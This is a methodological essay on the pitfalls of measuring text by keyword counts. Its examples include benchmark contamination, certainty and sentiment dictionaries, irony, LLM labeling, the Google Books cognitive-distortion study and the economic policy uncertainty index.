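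Models can also memorize a passage from altered copies that an n-gram test can miss. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) planted ten copies each of 100-token passages in books and trained a small model on the books. They then measured how well the model's predictions separated the planted passages from similar ones it had not seen, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ten exact copies gave 0.90. Changing four tokens in the repeated copies lowered this only to 0.87, and changing 32 lowered it to 0.68, still above the 0.59 for a single copy. These copies had only scattered changes, though, and a full paraphrase shares far fewer fragments with the original.

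Comparing a model's score on questions without a match in its training data with its score on the whole benchmark will understate the effect of contamination if the model has seen reworded versions of some unmatched questions. Some developers have concluded that contamination makes little difference because their models' two scores were about the same. *DataComp-LM* (2024) also reports no clear relationship between contamination and performance across its benchmarks.

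*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, 2025) found that a model can forget a test question after seeing 144 exact copies of it, if the training data is more than five times what a standard rule recommends for the model's size. A replication, *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), also found forgetting, but the effect of 144 repetitions remained statistically significant. So even a correct count of the copies in a corpus would not show how much they had raised a score.

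### Searching without an original

A benchmark question has an agreed wording to search from, and its answer helps a judge decide whether another text contains the same question. People still disagree about what to count. Yang and colleagues found training and test questions in GSM-8K that differed only in their names and numbers, much like the third library question, but did not settle whether these were contamination. The DataComp-LM researchers thought it was hard to write a general rule, partly because the decision can be subjective.

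Unlike a test question, the idea that "machines will turn on their makers" has no original wording. A researcher could still retrieve similar texts and have a model judge them, but would first have to write examples to search from. The results would depend on those examples, much as keyword results depend on who chooses the words. A search from an example about a murderous android would find other violent stories more readily than it would find a dry remark about keeping the plug within reach.

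The researcher would also have to decide how similar a text must be before the judge sees it. Yang and colleagues found no cutoff that worked for every subject, even within MMLU. At a cutoff of 0.8, their search picked out rewordings in abstract algebra but had trouble finding those in sociology. Lowering the cutoff to 0.4 returned many false matches in algebra. A single cutoff for novels, news reports and forum posts would probably give a different recall in each.

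The judge then needs a rule for which related cases to count. A story in which a robot disobeys its owner but harms nobody is related to the idea in roughly the way that two programming problems with the same algorithm are related. Excluding pairs of that kind would remove 63% of the CodeForces pairs. A researcher counting an idea has to choose the rule without an answer key, and should report how much the count changes when the rule changes.

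## Measuring certainty, sentiment and irony by keywords

Many researchers count words to measure an attitude, such as how gloomy a newspaper is or how sure a speaker sounds. They usually use a sentiment dictionary, a list of words marked as positive or negative. A program counts the listed words in a text and turns the totals into a score. Lists of words such as "definitely" and "perhaps" can score certainty in the same way.

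*When Certainty Is an Artifact* (Chen, 2026) tested keyword scores on 85 interviews with the investors Ray Dalio and Cathie Wood, the economist Kenneth Rogoff and the geopolitical analyst Peter Zeihan. A language model removed the interviewers' words, leaving 32,625 sentences. Chen scored each speaker's language by month for negative words (such as "crisis" and "debt"), emphatic words ("absolutely", "never", "everyone") and hedging words ("maybe", "might"), then calculated the correlations between the scores. A correlation of 1 means two scores rise and fall in step, 0 means they show no such relation, and −1 means one rises as the other falls.

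By this measure, all four speakers sounded more certain in their gloomier months, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.93. Chen then had another language model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, label every sentence as positive, negative or neutral, and as emphatic, hedged or neutral. When Chen compared the monthly shares of negative and emphatic sentences, Dalio's correlation fell from 0.851 to 0.206.

| Speaker | Months | Negative and emphatic: keywords | Negative and emphatic: model | Negative and hedged: keywords | Negative and hedged: model |
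| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dalio | 21 | 0.851 | 0.206 | 0.868 | 0.296 |
| Wood | 14 | 0.725 | −0.514 | 0.797 | 0.679 |
| Rogoff | 10 | 0.917 | 0.063 | 0.876 | 0.875 |
| Zeihan | 12 | 0.932 | −0.223 | 0.883 | 0.722 |

None of the model's correlations between negativity and emphasis is statistically significant. Chen concludes that the keyword result came from the method, because people use emphatic words when they talk about serious subjects, whether or not they are sure of what they say.

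### Certainty words in doubtful sentences

In one interview, Dalio said he could be relatively confident of some things, "but never absolutely totally confident". Chen's list includes "never" and "absolutely" as signs of certainty, so a sentence that admits doubt got a high certainty score. Chen calls this error syntactic blindness, meaning that the program counts words without regard to the grammar that connects them.

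A second error, which Chen calls polysemy blindness, comes from words with several meanings. When Dalio said "You have a certain body", he meant a particular body, but the program counted "certain" as a mark of confidence. A third error, which Chen calls categorical absence, comes from words that weaken a claim but appear on none of the lists, such as "almost" and "sort of". Dalio predicted that whoever wins the technology war will win "almost everything", and the program counted this as certain because of the word "everything".

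Some of these errors come from Chen's particular list and would be easy to fix. The program already reversed positive and negative words after "not" or "never", so "not stable" counted as negative, but it had no such rule for words about certainty. Adding one would fix "never absolutely totally confident". Counting "certainly" but not "certain" would exclude the sentence about the body. Chen also says the program ignored "maybe", although the word is on the printed list of hedging words.

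"I think" is harder to interpret. It can weaken everything that follows, and one of Dalio's sentences that begins this way is 202 words long. It can also be a habit of speech that gives little evidence of how sure the speaker is. A longer keyword list would detect the phrase but not distinguish between these uses.

To see how common such errors were, Chen took the 547 Dalio sentences that contained at least one emphatic keyword. The model labelled 135 of them as hedged and 88 as neutral, 41% in total. If the model was right, the list had a precision of 59%. Its recall is unknown, because this check covered only sentences with a listed word. The list would miss "I am convinced this will happen", which Chen gives as an example of real commitment, because it contains none of the emphatic words.

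### A mistake in the monthly scores

Misread sentences may not be the main reason why the keyword correlations were so high. Chen calculates a category's score for a month as

score = (matches in the month × 30,000) / (average length of one video in characters)

The aim is a score for a typical interview of 30,000 characters. But the matches come from all the month's videos, while the length is that of a single average video. The formula therefore amounts to

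**score = (matches per 30,000 characters) × (number of videos in the month)**

Suppose a speaker uses 50 negative words and 20 emphatic words in every interview of 30,000 characters. A month with one interview gets scores of 50 and 20, while a month with five gets 250 and 100, although the speaker talks the same way in both. Every category rises in months with more interviews, so the categories are correlated.

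The effect can create a strong correlation where the speaker's word use shows none. In these four invented months, each interview again has 30,000 characters:

| Month | Videos | Negative words per interview | Emphatic words per interview | Negative score | Emphatic score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 50 | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| B | 1 | 60 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| C | 5 | 50 | 30 | 250 | 150 |
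| D | 5 | 60 | 20 | 300 | 100 |

The correlation between negative and emphatic words per interview is exactly 0. The correlation between the scores is 0.88.

Chen never mentions this effect and describes the scores as adjusted for the length of the interviews. The code was not public when the paper appeared, so the program may have divided correctly, with the error only in the printed formula. If the program followed the formula, the size of the distortion depends on how unevenly the interviews were spread over time. Dalio gave 35 in 21 months, including five in January 2026, which is uneven but less extreme than the invented example.

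The other keyword results are much like what this mistake would produce. Negative words correlated about as strongly with hedging words (0.80 to 0.88) as with emphatic ones, which is odd if the scores measure opposite attitudes but expected if both rise with the number of videos. Chen instead attributes the similar results for four very different speakers to a general feature of language. Chen repeated the analysis with two established word lists, one from the psychological dictionary LIWC-22 and one by the linguist Ken Hyland, and got correlations of 0.63 to 0.97. These correlations are weaker support than they seem, because the formula would inflate them for any word list.

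The model's correlations do not have this problem, because they compare shares of sentences. But this means Chen changed both the way of judging certainty and the way of adjusting for the amount of speech, so nobody can tell from the published figures how much each change contributed to the fall from 0.851 to 0.206. Recalculating the keyword scores as plain rates would separate the two effects and require no new data. Even the model's figure for Dalio is imprecise, because with only 21 months of data its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.25 to 0.59.

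This criticism doesn't affect the misread sentences, because anyone can read them and see the error. It also doesn't affect the keyword finding that positive words outweighed negative ones in only 3 of Dalio's 21 months, since multiplying both totals by the number of videos cannot change which is larger. But that finding is weak evidence of his mood, because a list that includes "debt", "deficit" and "inflation" as negative words will make almost any interview with an investor about the economy look gloomy.

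The model's correlation between negativity and hedging is also calculated correctly. It is 0.68 or more for three of the speakers, and Chen takes it as evidence that pessimists hedge. A further check casts doubt on that reading. Doubao and GPT-5.4 labelled the same ten random samples of 100 sentences. In these samples, negative sentences were no more likely than others to be hedged (the average correlations were 0.007 and 0.013) and slightly more likely to be emphatic (0.183 and 0.124). A month can contain many negative sentences and many hedged ones without the speaker hedging the negative claims.

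Language models produced all of these labels, so the 41% figure is the rate at which a model's label differed from a word list's. Human readers might have agreed with the list on some of the sentences.

### Dictionaries compared with human readers

*The Validity of Sentiment Analysis* (van Atteveldt, van der Velden and Boukes, 2021) did use human labels. It compared trained coders, paid crowd workers, many dictionaries and several kinds of machine learning on Dutch headlines about the economy. The dataset has 6,322 headlines labelled negative, neutral or positive, according to *A Corpus Of Dutch News Headlines* in the grafzahl R documentation.

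Trained coders and crowd workers did best. None of the dictionaries came close to acceptable validity. Machine learning did substantially better than the dictionaries but worse than people, though that comparison predates today's language models. *Enhancing Theory Informed Dictionary Approaches with Glass box Machine Learning* (2022) cites this study and a related one for the conclusion that dictionaries are barely more reliable than chance.

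Headlines are hard to score by counting words because they are so short that one misread word can decide the result. In a longer text, some errors may cancel out, but the choice of dictionary can still change the findings. Chan, Bajjalieh and colleagues (2021) examined 37 dictionary-based scores on a large collection of news and related news sentiment to the approval ratings of American presidents. Whether the relationship was statistically significant depended on the score they used. Sentiment dictionaries can also misclassify words in texts from a particular period. For example, "trump" appears as a positive word, which fits its meaning in card games but not its use as the name of an American president.

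The case for dictionaries is stronger when researchers combine them. Van der Veen and Bleich (2024), in *The advantages of lexicon-based sentiment analysis in an age of machine learning*, average the scores from several general-purpose lists and report strong results on benchmark datasets from different fields. They accept that the method may be less accurate than machine learning, but argue that it transfers better between subjects. Averaging should reduce the effect of one list's odd entries, but it cannot remove an error that all the lists share, such as scoring an ironic compliment as positive.

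A dictionary made for one subject can also do well on that subject, although *Enhancing Theory Informed Dictionary Approaches with Glass box Machine Learning* still rates such dictionaries below human coding. Word lists can be useful for finding broad patterns too. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined posts from the #Keep4o protests, in which users asked OpenAI to keep its model GPT-4o. The researchers compared their word lists with human labels and decided to treat the lists as coarse measures. The human coders themselves agreed only moderately on one of the features counted, at about 0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

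Sentiment scores can also be more accurate for a set of texts as a whole than for each text. *Validating daily social media macroscopes of emotions* (2021) found that the combined sentiment of posts on Twitter and on the website of the newspaper *Der Standard* tracked the mood that the newspaper's readers reported. A trend in daily averages can be valid despite errors on single posts if those errors stay about the same from day to day. The study only partly supports word lists, because its measure averaged the LIWC dictionary with a trained model.

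Human labels depend on what researchers ask raters to judge. *Measuring Sentiment News with Transformer-Based Language Models* (2026) reports a preregistered study in which raters judged the tone and emotional content of financial news and ignored its economic substance. Under those instructions, a flat report of a bankruptcy could be neutral, though very bad news for the shareholders. Chen's list counts "bankruptcy" as negative however calmly the speaker mentions it. Comparing such a list with these raters would partly measure the difference between two definitions of sentiment.

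### Attitudes turned around by irony

Irony can distort a count more than a missed word can, because an ironic text may be counted under the opposite sentiment. *A Neural Approach to Irony Generation* (2019) describes a program that makes plain sentences ironic, for example by turning "I hate to be ignored" into "I love to be ignored". Both sentences express the same complaint, but a sentiment dictionary would count "hate" as negative and "love" as positive. The program needed separate sentiment classifiers for ironic and plain sentences.

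Suppose that 600 of 1,000 posts about a company criticize it and 400 praise it, so critical posts lead by 200. If a program misses 60 of the critical posts, the measured lead falls to 140. If those 60 are ironic and the program counts them as praise, the totals become 540 and 460, and the measured lead falls to 80. Each reversed post therefore reduces the lead by two, twice as much as a missed post. An increase in irony could look like a change of opinion even if nobody had changed their mind.

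Authors sometimes label their own irony. For SemEval-2018, a language-processing competition, organizers collected tweets tagged #irony, #sarcasm or #not, and human readers then checked and classified them. *IIIDYT at SemEval-2018 Task 3* (2018), by one of the competing teams, reports that 1,728 of the 2,396 ironic tweets (72%) had a polarity contrast, meaning that the literal attitude was the opposite of the intended one. Another 267 used some other kind of verbal irony, and 401 described situations that turned out contrary to expectation.

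A program that took every word literally could reverse the attitude in roughly 72% of these ironic tweets. A real dictionary's error rate could differ, because some of the tweets may contain no listed words and others may contain positive and negative words that cancel out. To measure that rate, a researcher would have to run the dictionary on the tweets and compare its scores with readers' judgements of the intended attitude.

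The dataset also does not show how common irony is, because the organizers matched the ironic tweets with an equal number of non-ironic ones. Their method also favored irony that authors had marked with a hashtag, which novelists and newspaper columnists rarely do. Someone still has to read the tweets, because a hashtag does not always mark irony. *NIHRIO at SemEval-2018 Task 3* (2018), by another competing team, gives the example "Had no sleep and have got school now #not happy", which is a literal complaint. A search for "#not" would return it along with tweets whose authors used the tag to show that they meant the opposite of what they had written.

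A sentiment dictionary would probably count the invented remark about silicon butlers who will "stay grateful for ever" as a positive statement about AI, because it contains "grateful". Many hateful posts only imply hostility, so they may contain no relevant word for a dictionary to match.

### Replacing the dictionary with a language model

A language model can use the whole sentence. Chen's model labelled "never absolutely totally confident" as hedged, and models can often recognize irony too. Replacing the dictionary with a model is therefore a sensible response to many of these errors, but researchers still have to check that the labels measure the attitude they want to study.

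Labels can be consistent without being accurate. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) examines responses to the European Commission's public consultation on its planned AI law. In 348 cases, the same organization or person had written a free-text submission and answered survey questions about AI on a scale from 0 to 5. A language model, Qwen3.5, scored each submission on the same scale for concern about safety, concern about rights and support for explainability (people's ability to find out how an AI system reaches its decisions). The researchers ran the model five times and compared its scores with the survey answers.

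| Subject | Agreement between the model's five runs | Correlation with survey answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | 0.995 | 0.029 |
| Rights | 0.996 | 0.176 |
| Explainability | 0.994 | 0.097 |

The model gave almost the same scores every time, but those scores had virtually no relation to the same respondents' survey answers. A keyword program would be even more repeatable, since it returns identical counts on every run, including for sentences it misclassifies.

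The model had to judge whether a text talked about safety risks, while survey respondents reported how concerned they were, so the comparison does not show that the model misread the submissions. A company may write at length about safety because the regulator has asked about it, and a worried organization may use its submission to discuss something else. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina then rewrote the instructions, asking the model to predict the survey answers and giving it examples. The correlations were still only 0.046 to 0.163.

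The gap between submissions and survey answers also differed between groups. With both measures on a common scale, business associations expressed much more concern in their submissions than in the survey, by 1.0 on average. Public authorities expressed less, by 0.7, though the sample included only 15 of them. Ranking these groups by the concern in their submissions would therefore misrepresent how concerned they said they were in the survey.

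Batzdorfer and Santagiustina do not treat the survey as the truth, since its wording and setting also affect the answers. Human readers who had only the submissions might have predicted the survey answers just as badly. The right check depends on the question. Counting the texts that express concern about AI requires readers' labels for those texts, but measuring how concerned the writers are requires evidence from outside the texts, which better labels alone won't supply.

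Chen suggests that models from different companies could check each other when human labels would cost too much. Agreement between two models is more informative than agreement between two runs of one model, but different models may still make the same mistakes. Chen's own check is also weaker than it sounds because it compared average correlations, not the labels of individual sentences. Two models could each label 20 out of 100 sentences as emphatic without choosing any of the same sentences.

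Two readers would probably have needed only a few days to label the 547 Dalio sentences that contain emphatic keywords, along with a random sample of the other sentences to estimate how many emphatic ones the list had missed.

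## Google Books and the reported rise of distorted thinking

Researchers have also used word counts to study the mental state of whole societies. In 2021, Bollen, ten Thij and colleagues, in *Historical language records reveal a surge of cognitive distortions in recent decades*, counted several hundred short phrases in more than 14 million books. The phrases were meant to mark cognitive distortions, which are overly negative and inaccurate ways of thinking that psychologists associate with depression and anxiety. The counts had risen in recent decades to levels above those of the Great Depression and both World Wars, and Bollen and colleagues thought that large populations might be under growing stress. Within months, three critics argued that the rise came from a change in the books Google had collected, mainly the addition of more fiction.

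### The phrase list

A panel of specialists in cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches patients to notice and correct distorted thoughts, compiled the English list. According to *Naturalistic Online Language as a Marker of Depression*, a phrase needed a unanimous vote to be included. The panel chose 241 phrases of one to five words, which marked 12 types of distortion. Therapists and native speakers then translated the list into Spanish and German, and translated it back to check the meaning. The Spanish list has 435 entries and the German one 296, because both languages have more grammatical forms than English.

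The panel chose common expressions and meant them to count in any context. Bollen and colleagues treat "I am a" as a sign of labeling, whether the next word is "loser" or "lady". The other four phrases in the table come from the blog post *Global Catastrophizing* (2021), which is about the study, and from *Prevalence of Cognitive Distortion Markers in a Suicide Prevention Chat Service*, which applied the same list to chat messages. The harmless sentences in the table are invented.

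| Phrase | Distortion | Harmless sentence that also counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I am a | Labeling | I am a dentist. |
| everyone knows | Mindreading | Everyone knows the chorus, so join in. |
| you always | Overgeneralizing | Do you always take this train? |
| will never end | Catastrophizing | Write out pi and the digits will never end. |
| never | Dichotomous (all-or-nothing) reasoning | She had never been to Leeds. |

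Bollen and colleagues did not estimate what share of the matches in books express a distortion. Their evidence for the list of phrases came mainly from an earlier study, in which people with depression used them significantly more often on social media than a random sample of users did. This is evidence that the phrases are linked to depression, but both groups were writing social media posts, so the comparison could not show how the counts would change if a corpus contained more novels and fewer chemistry textbooks.

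### The reported surge

The researchers divided each phrase's yearly count by the number of full stops, question marks and exclamation marks in that year's books, which is roughly the number of sentences. They then put every phrase on a common scale, the z-score:

z = (rate in that year − average rate for 1895–2019) / standard deviation of the yearly rates

A z-score of 2 means the phrase's frequency was two standard deviations above its long-run average. The chart for each language shows the median score across all its phrases, so a rare phrase has as much influence as a common one.

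| Books | Number | Course of the scores | Recent level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US English | 9,018,119 | Fell to a low in 1978, then rose, faster after 1999 and again after 2007 | Almost 2 standard deviations above earlier levels, apart from a peak in 1899 |
| Spanish | 1,658,438 | Fairly stable until 1984, then rose | More than 1 above the historical baseline |
| German | 3,843,962 | Peaks around both World Wars, a plateau from the 1950s, a jump from 2007 | Nearly 2 above the historical mean |

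To see whether chance could produce this pattern, the researchers drew 10,000 sets of 241 random phrases from the same data. Each set had as many phrases of each length as the real list, and each phrase had to occur in at least 100 of the 125 years. In all three languages, the recent scores were well above the range that contained 95% of the random sets. The researchers also resampled their own phrases 10,000 times. This had little effect on the result, so it doesn't depend on a few odd phrases. Resampling the phrases can't reveal a problem with the books, though, because every sample uses the same books.

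Bollen and colleagues mention the Great Recession, inequality and social media as possible causes, but call this speculation. They regard the German wartime peaks as a sign that the phrases respond to events. These peaks are probably the best evidence in the paper, since a recent increase in fiction cannot explain a peak in 1946. But publishers published fewer books during wars and economic collapses, and the kinds of books they printed may have changed too.

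### What is in Google Books

The Google Books data began with scans from university libraries. *Characterizing the Google Books corpus* (Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds, 2015) compares the collection to a library with one copy of each book. So a book that nobody read counts as much as a bestseller of the same length, and a prolific author counts for more than one who writes little. Upton Sinclair, for example, published 11 novels about a character called Lanny Budd between 1940 and 1953. In the fiction part of the corpus, "Lanny" occurs more often than "Hitler" for most of the Second World War.

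Pechenick and colleagues compared word frequencies between decades and ranked the words and punctuation marks that contributed most to the difference. Between the 1950s and the 1980s, the top two were the opening and closing parentheses. "Data", "model" and "percent" also rose, and in the 1960s "Figure" overtook "figure". This suggests that scientific publications took up a growing share of the corpus. Even Google's fiction collection contained so much medical writing in its first version that "patients" was among the words that rose most. The second version, from 2012, was much cleaner.

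This growth had already misled researchers once. An earlier study found that mentions of later years in the twentieth century faded faster than mentions of earlier ones, and concluded that people were forgetting the past more quickly. Mentions of later years also peaked higher. Pechenick and colleagues found no such rise in peaks in the cleaner fiction collection and suggest that the whole effect came from scientific papers, which cite recent work by year.

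Their data stopped in 2000, before much of the reported surge. The historian Benjamin Schmidt, one of the three critics, pointed out that Google's sources changed at about that time. Broadstreet's *Friends Don’t Let Friends Use Google NGrams* (2021) summarizes his argument that older books entered the corpus through library scans and newer ones through agreements with publishers. Publishers also sell reprints of old books. The frequencies of "thou", "thy" and "thee" all jumped around 2016, presumably without any revival of the words in speech.

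*The rise and fall of rationality in language* (Scheffer, van de Leemput and colleagues, 2021), which shares two authors with the distortion study, estimates that fiction made up about 5% of the English data until 1975 and about 35% in recent years. The US scores in that study reached their low point in 1978.

### How a changing mix creates a trend

Suppose a phrase is ten times as common in fiction as in non-fiction, and neither kind of book changes. Let the rate in non-fiction be 1, so that the rate in fiction is 10. If fiction's share of the text rises from 10% to 30%, the overall rate almost doubles:

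| | Fiction 10% of the text | Fiction 30% of the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From non-fiction | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 |
| From fiction | 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 | 0.3 × 10 = 3.0 |
| Overall rate | 1.9 | 3.7 |

No writer in this example has changed how often they use the phrase. Dividing by the number of sentences doesn't help, because the increase is in the rate per sentence. Researchers can correct for the change in shares by calculating the rate separately for each kind of book and combining the two rates using the same shares in both years. With fiction fixed at 10%, the overall rate stays at 1.9. But this requires reliable labels for fiction and for every other genre whose share has changed.

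In the original paper, Bollen and colleagues did consider the mix of books. They reasoned that the growth of technical writing should have made the phrases rarer, since many of them concern personal matters. This is sound for most of the twentieth century and may explain part of the decline in the US scores up to 1978. But they missed the growth in fiction that would have pushed the scores up during the decades of the surge.

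### The criticism and the reply

Schmidt, Piantadosi and Mahowald (2021) argued in *Uncontrolled corpus composition drives an apparent surge in cognitive distortions* that the changing mix of books in the corpus had produced the rise. Bollen, ten Thij and colleagues (2021) describe two analyses from that letter in *Reply to Schmidt et al*. The first, a linear regression, showed that the more typical a word was of fiction, the more its use had risen. The second showed that the distortion phrases had risen and fallen with the individual words in them.

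The regression is what one would expect if Google had added more novels. It would look much the same if writers of every kind had begun to write more like novelists, so it cannot show on its own which of these happened. Bollen and colleagues reply to the other analysis that a phrase's frequency has to follow that of its words, since nobody can write "completely bad" without "completely" and "bad", and that each of these words marks distorted thinking anyway. That argument works for "completely bad" but hardly for "I am a". If "I", "am" and "a" all become more common, the phrase will too, and the most likely reason is more writing in the first person.

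The critics had also noted that "Derrida" appears more often in books than "The Beatles", so frequency in books is a poor guide to what most people cared about. Bollen and colleagues reply that they compare a phrase only with itself in other years. This answers the objection if the gap between books and society stays about the same from year to year, which the critics doubted.

The reply makes three further points about fiction, one of which is that the random phrases already control for changes in the corpus. They control for the growth in the number of books, but only partly for genre. Some random phrases will be typical of novels and others of engineering reports, so when fiction expands, some rise and others fall. A list made up mostly of phrases common in fiction can therefore rise above the random range even if nobody's thinking has changed. A fairer comparison would use random phrases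 that are as skewed toward fiction as the distortion phrases. According to Broadstreet, Schmidt gave "toes" and "hair" as words that are more common in fiction. A similar surge in phrases about toes and hair would not be evidence of distorted thinking.

The distortion phrases are about 43% more common in fiction than in English books overall, a much smaller difference than in the invented example. Bollen and colleagues calculate in their reply that the growth of fiction would have raised the phrases' rate by only 16% between 1980 and 2019. This is plausible. If the phrases are 1.5 times as common in fiction as in non-fiction, a rise in fiction's share from 5% to 35% raises the overall rate from 1.025 to 1.175 times the non-fiction rate, or by about 15%. But if the 43% refers to recent books, of which about a third are fiction, the phrases must be almost 1.9 times as common in fiction as in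 non-fiction, and the increase is about 25%.

They describe 16% as much less than the observed shift, but the published shift is in standard deviations and cannot be compared directly with a percentage. If a phrase's rate is constant for 105 years and then 16% higher for the last 20, its z-score in those 20 years is 2.3. A rise of 160% would give the same z-score, because the larger rise increases the standard deviation in the same proportion. Real rates fluctuate, which complicates this, but a surge of almost two standard deviations could still be a modest percentage increase. A chart of the plain rates would show whether 16% is a small part of the rise or most of it.

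The strongest part of the reply is a direct test in which the researchers subtracted the counts in Google's fiction collection from those for all English books and repeated the analysis. The curve hardly changed. This is good evidence that the books Google labels as fiction did not create the whole pattern, but weaker evidence about the size of the rise, because a curve of z-scores can keep its shape while the underlying increase shrinks.

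The subtraction also leaves some fiction behind. Scheffer and colleagues, whose paper appeared six weeks after the reply, warn that the English data without the fiction collection "cannot be considered free of fiction". The subtraction doesn't hold constant the shares of memoirs, self-help books and textbooks among the remaining books either. And as *Guideline for improving the reliability of Google Ngram studies* notes, the fiction collection doesn't separate American from British English, although the original result concerned books published in the United States. Subtracting the English fiction collection also cannot test the Spanish and German results.

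Scheffer and colleagues offer some indirect support for a real change in language. They studied different words, comparing those related to intuition and emotion with those related to science and reasoning. In recent decades, the balance moved toward intuition in fiction, in the remaining English books and in the *New York Times*, which Google's choice of books doesn't affect. The surge was smaller when fiction was excluded, and they think fiction's growing share of the books likely explains the difference.

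The phrases have probably become more common in English for reasons beyond the growth of labeled fiction, but the size of that increase is unknown. The claim that thinking has become more distorted needs further evidence, because a shift toward more personal or conversational writing would raise many of the same counts.

### A character's words and the author's

Fiction would cause a problem even if its share of the corpus had never changed. Suppose a cheerful author writes a comic novel in which a hypochondriac tells his doctor, "I am a dying man and everyone knows it." The sentence contains two phrases from the list, but only the character's thinking is distorted, not the author's or the reader's. The same distinction between character and author or reader applies to fictional AIs that threaten humanity.

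This sentence belongs in a count of how often books depict distorted thinking, but it is a false hit in a count of how often authors think this way. A claim about a society's mental state needs something closer to the second count, along with some reason to believe that authors resemble everyone else. Bollen and colleagues acknowledge that authors' mental health may not reflect changes in society.

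Keeping fiction's share constant would not remove this problem, because the amount of dialogue within novels also changes. When Pechenick and colleagues compared the 1940s with the 1930s in the cleaner fiction collection, an increase in quotation marks contributed most to the difference, which implies more dialogue. Novels also had more contractions and question marks in the 1980s than in the 1950s. Phrases such as "I am a" and "you always" are more common in conversation than in descriptions of a landscape, so an increase in dialogue could raise their counts by itself.

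Non-fiction quotes people too. A self-help book may print "I am a loser" to teach readers to stop thinking it, and Bollen and colleagues print it in their own paper to explain what a distortion is. If publishers brought out more books about cognitive therapy, the count would rise because more people were learning to correct such thoughts.

### Checking the passages

Telling these possibilities apart would require reading the phrases in context. Nobody appears to have published such a check of the Google Books result. The public data don't allow one, because they contain only yearly counts of phrases of up to five words, without titles or authors. Broadstreet recommends a tool built on HathiTrust, a digital library whose records let researchers separate books by subject and place of publication. Researchers have checked other Google Books trends against better-documented collections. For example,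 *Birth of the cool* (Morin and Acerbi, 2017), which studies the decline of emotional language in novels, supplements the Google data with two collections of English-language fiction that have detailed records.

To check the distortion study, researchers could take a random sample of matches from each decade and each genre. Readers would mark who is speaking, whether the thought is distorted and whether the author seems to share it. They would also need to read some passages that contain none of the listed phrases.

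People can make such judgements, but imperfectly. In *One-shot intervention reduces online engagement with distorted content*, people read a guide of less than 250 words and then judged whether 30 tweets contained a distortion. On average, they judged about 79% of the tweets correctly, and some tweets were impossible to judge without more context. A novel supplies that context, though a reader might need several pages to tell whether a character's despair is reasonable.

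A language model could do much of the reading. *Validating the architecture of cognitive distortions in Russian discourse* cites correlations of 0.59 to 0.77 for language models detecting psychological traits and states in text, and 0.20 to 0.30 for dictionaries. However, *Signs of Struggle* (2025) found that models trained to detect distortions did substantially worse on Dutch teenagers' forum posts, because the language and style differed from their training data. German novels from 1895 and American memoirs from 2019 differ at least as much, so human readers would have to check the model's labels separately for each period, language and genre.

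## The economic policy uncertainty index: a keyword count that was checked

*Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (Baker, Bloom and Davis, 2016) counts newspaper articles about economic policy uncertainty, meaning doubt about who will make economic decisions, what they will decide, or what the effects will be. Banks, hedge funds and policymakers use the index, and economists use it to study investment and employment. The index is probably the best case for counting words, because its creators had people read thousands of the articles and compared the results with the keyword count.

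### How the index works

An article counts if it contains at least one term from each of three groups:

| Group | Terms |
| --- | --- |
| Economy | economic, economy |
| Uncertainty | uncertain, uncertainty |
| Policy | Congress, deficit, Federal Reserve, legislation, regulation, White House |

Variants such as "regulatory" and "the Fed" also count. The search covers ten large American newspapers from January 1985. The monthly index takes four steps:

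1. Divide each paper's matching articles by all the articles it published that month.
2. Divide each paper's monthly shares by their standard deviation in 1985–2009.
3. Average the results across the ten papers.
4. Multiply the whole series by the constant that makes its 1985–2009 mean equal 100.

The second step keeps a newspaper that often covers the economy from dominating the average. Suppose the matching share rises from 0.2% to 0.4% in a general newspaper and from 1% to 2% in a business newspaper. If their standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.5 percentage points, dividing each share by its newspaper's standard deviation gives a rise from 2 to 4 for both.

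An index value of 200 therefore means twice the average for 1985–2009. It doesn't show what share of articles discuss policy uncertainty. This scaling helps with tracking changes, since a search that always misses the same share of relevant articles can still show a trend. That share can even differ between newspapers, because dividing each newspaper's figures by their own standard deviation cancels out the difference.

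A constant background of false hits does not cancel, as these invented figures show:

| | Quiet month | Tense month | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Articles that discuss policy uncertainty | 2.0% | 4.0% | 100% |
| Hits, if the search finds a tenth of them | 0.2% | 0.4% | 100% |
| Hits, with false hits of another 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 50% |

All three rows rise and fall together, so they would correlate perfectly over any number of months, but the last row shows only half the true increase. A high correlation is therefore better evidence of when a peak occurred than of how large it was.

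### The audit

Baker and colleagues spent six months designing their audit and another 18 months running it. Students at the University of Chicago read 12,009 articles from eight newspapers, published between 1900 and 2012, and decided whether each one discussed economic policy uncertainty. They had a 65-page guide, at least 100 practice articles each, and weekly meetings about hard cases. They read the articles in random order so that the effects of their growing experience would not be mistaken for a change in the newspapers over time.

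All 12,009 articles came from those that already contained the economy and uncertainty terms. Only 0.5% of articles in the ten newspapers contain both, so a random sample of the same size from all their articles would have included about 60 that did.

The audit also supplied the policy terms. When students marked an article as relevant, they noted the policy words in the passage, and 15 words came up often. A program then classified the articles using each of about 32,000 combinations of four or more of these words, and compared the results with the students' classifications. The researchers chose the combination with the lowest sum of false positive and false negative rates. It excludes "tax", partly because of articles like a 1991 *New York Times* report on Treasury prices, which mentioned tax-exempt securities but no policy. More complicated rules, such as requiring "government" and "tax"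 together, did no better.

The human and keyword series correlated at 0.86 by quarter for 1985–2012 and at 0.93 by year for 1900–2010. The gap between the two quarterly series was almost uncorrelated with economic growth (−0.02) and with the human series (0.004). This matters because errors that grew in recessions could have created a false link between uncertainty and the economy.

Other checks did not depend on the students. Baker and colleagues replaced the policy terms with "stock price", "equity price" and "stock market", their first attempt at such a list. The resulting index correlated at 0.73 with the VIX, a measure of expected stock market volatility calculated from option prices. Versions of the policy index from the five most Republican and the five most Democratic newspapers correlated at 0.92 with each other.

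### What the 0.86 tests

The human series is less independent of the keywords than it sounds. For each quarter, the researchers calculated

human index = (share of audited articles that students marked relevant) × (share of all articles with economy and uncertainty terms)

keyword index = (share of audited articles with a policy term) × (share of all articles with economy and uncertainty terms)

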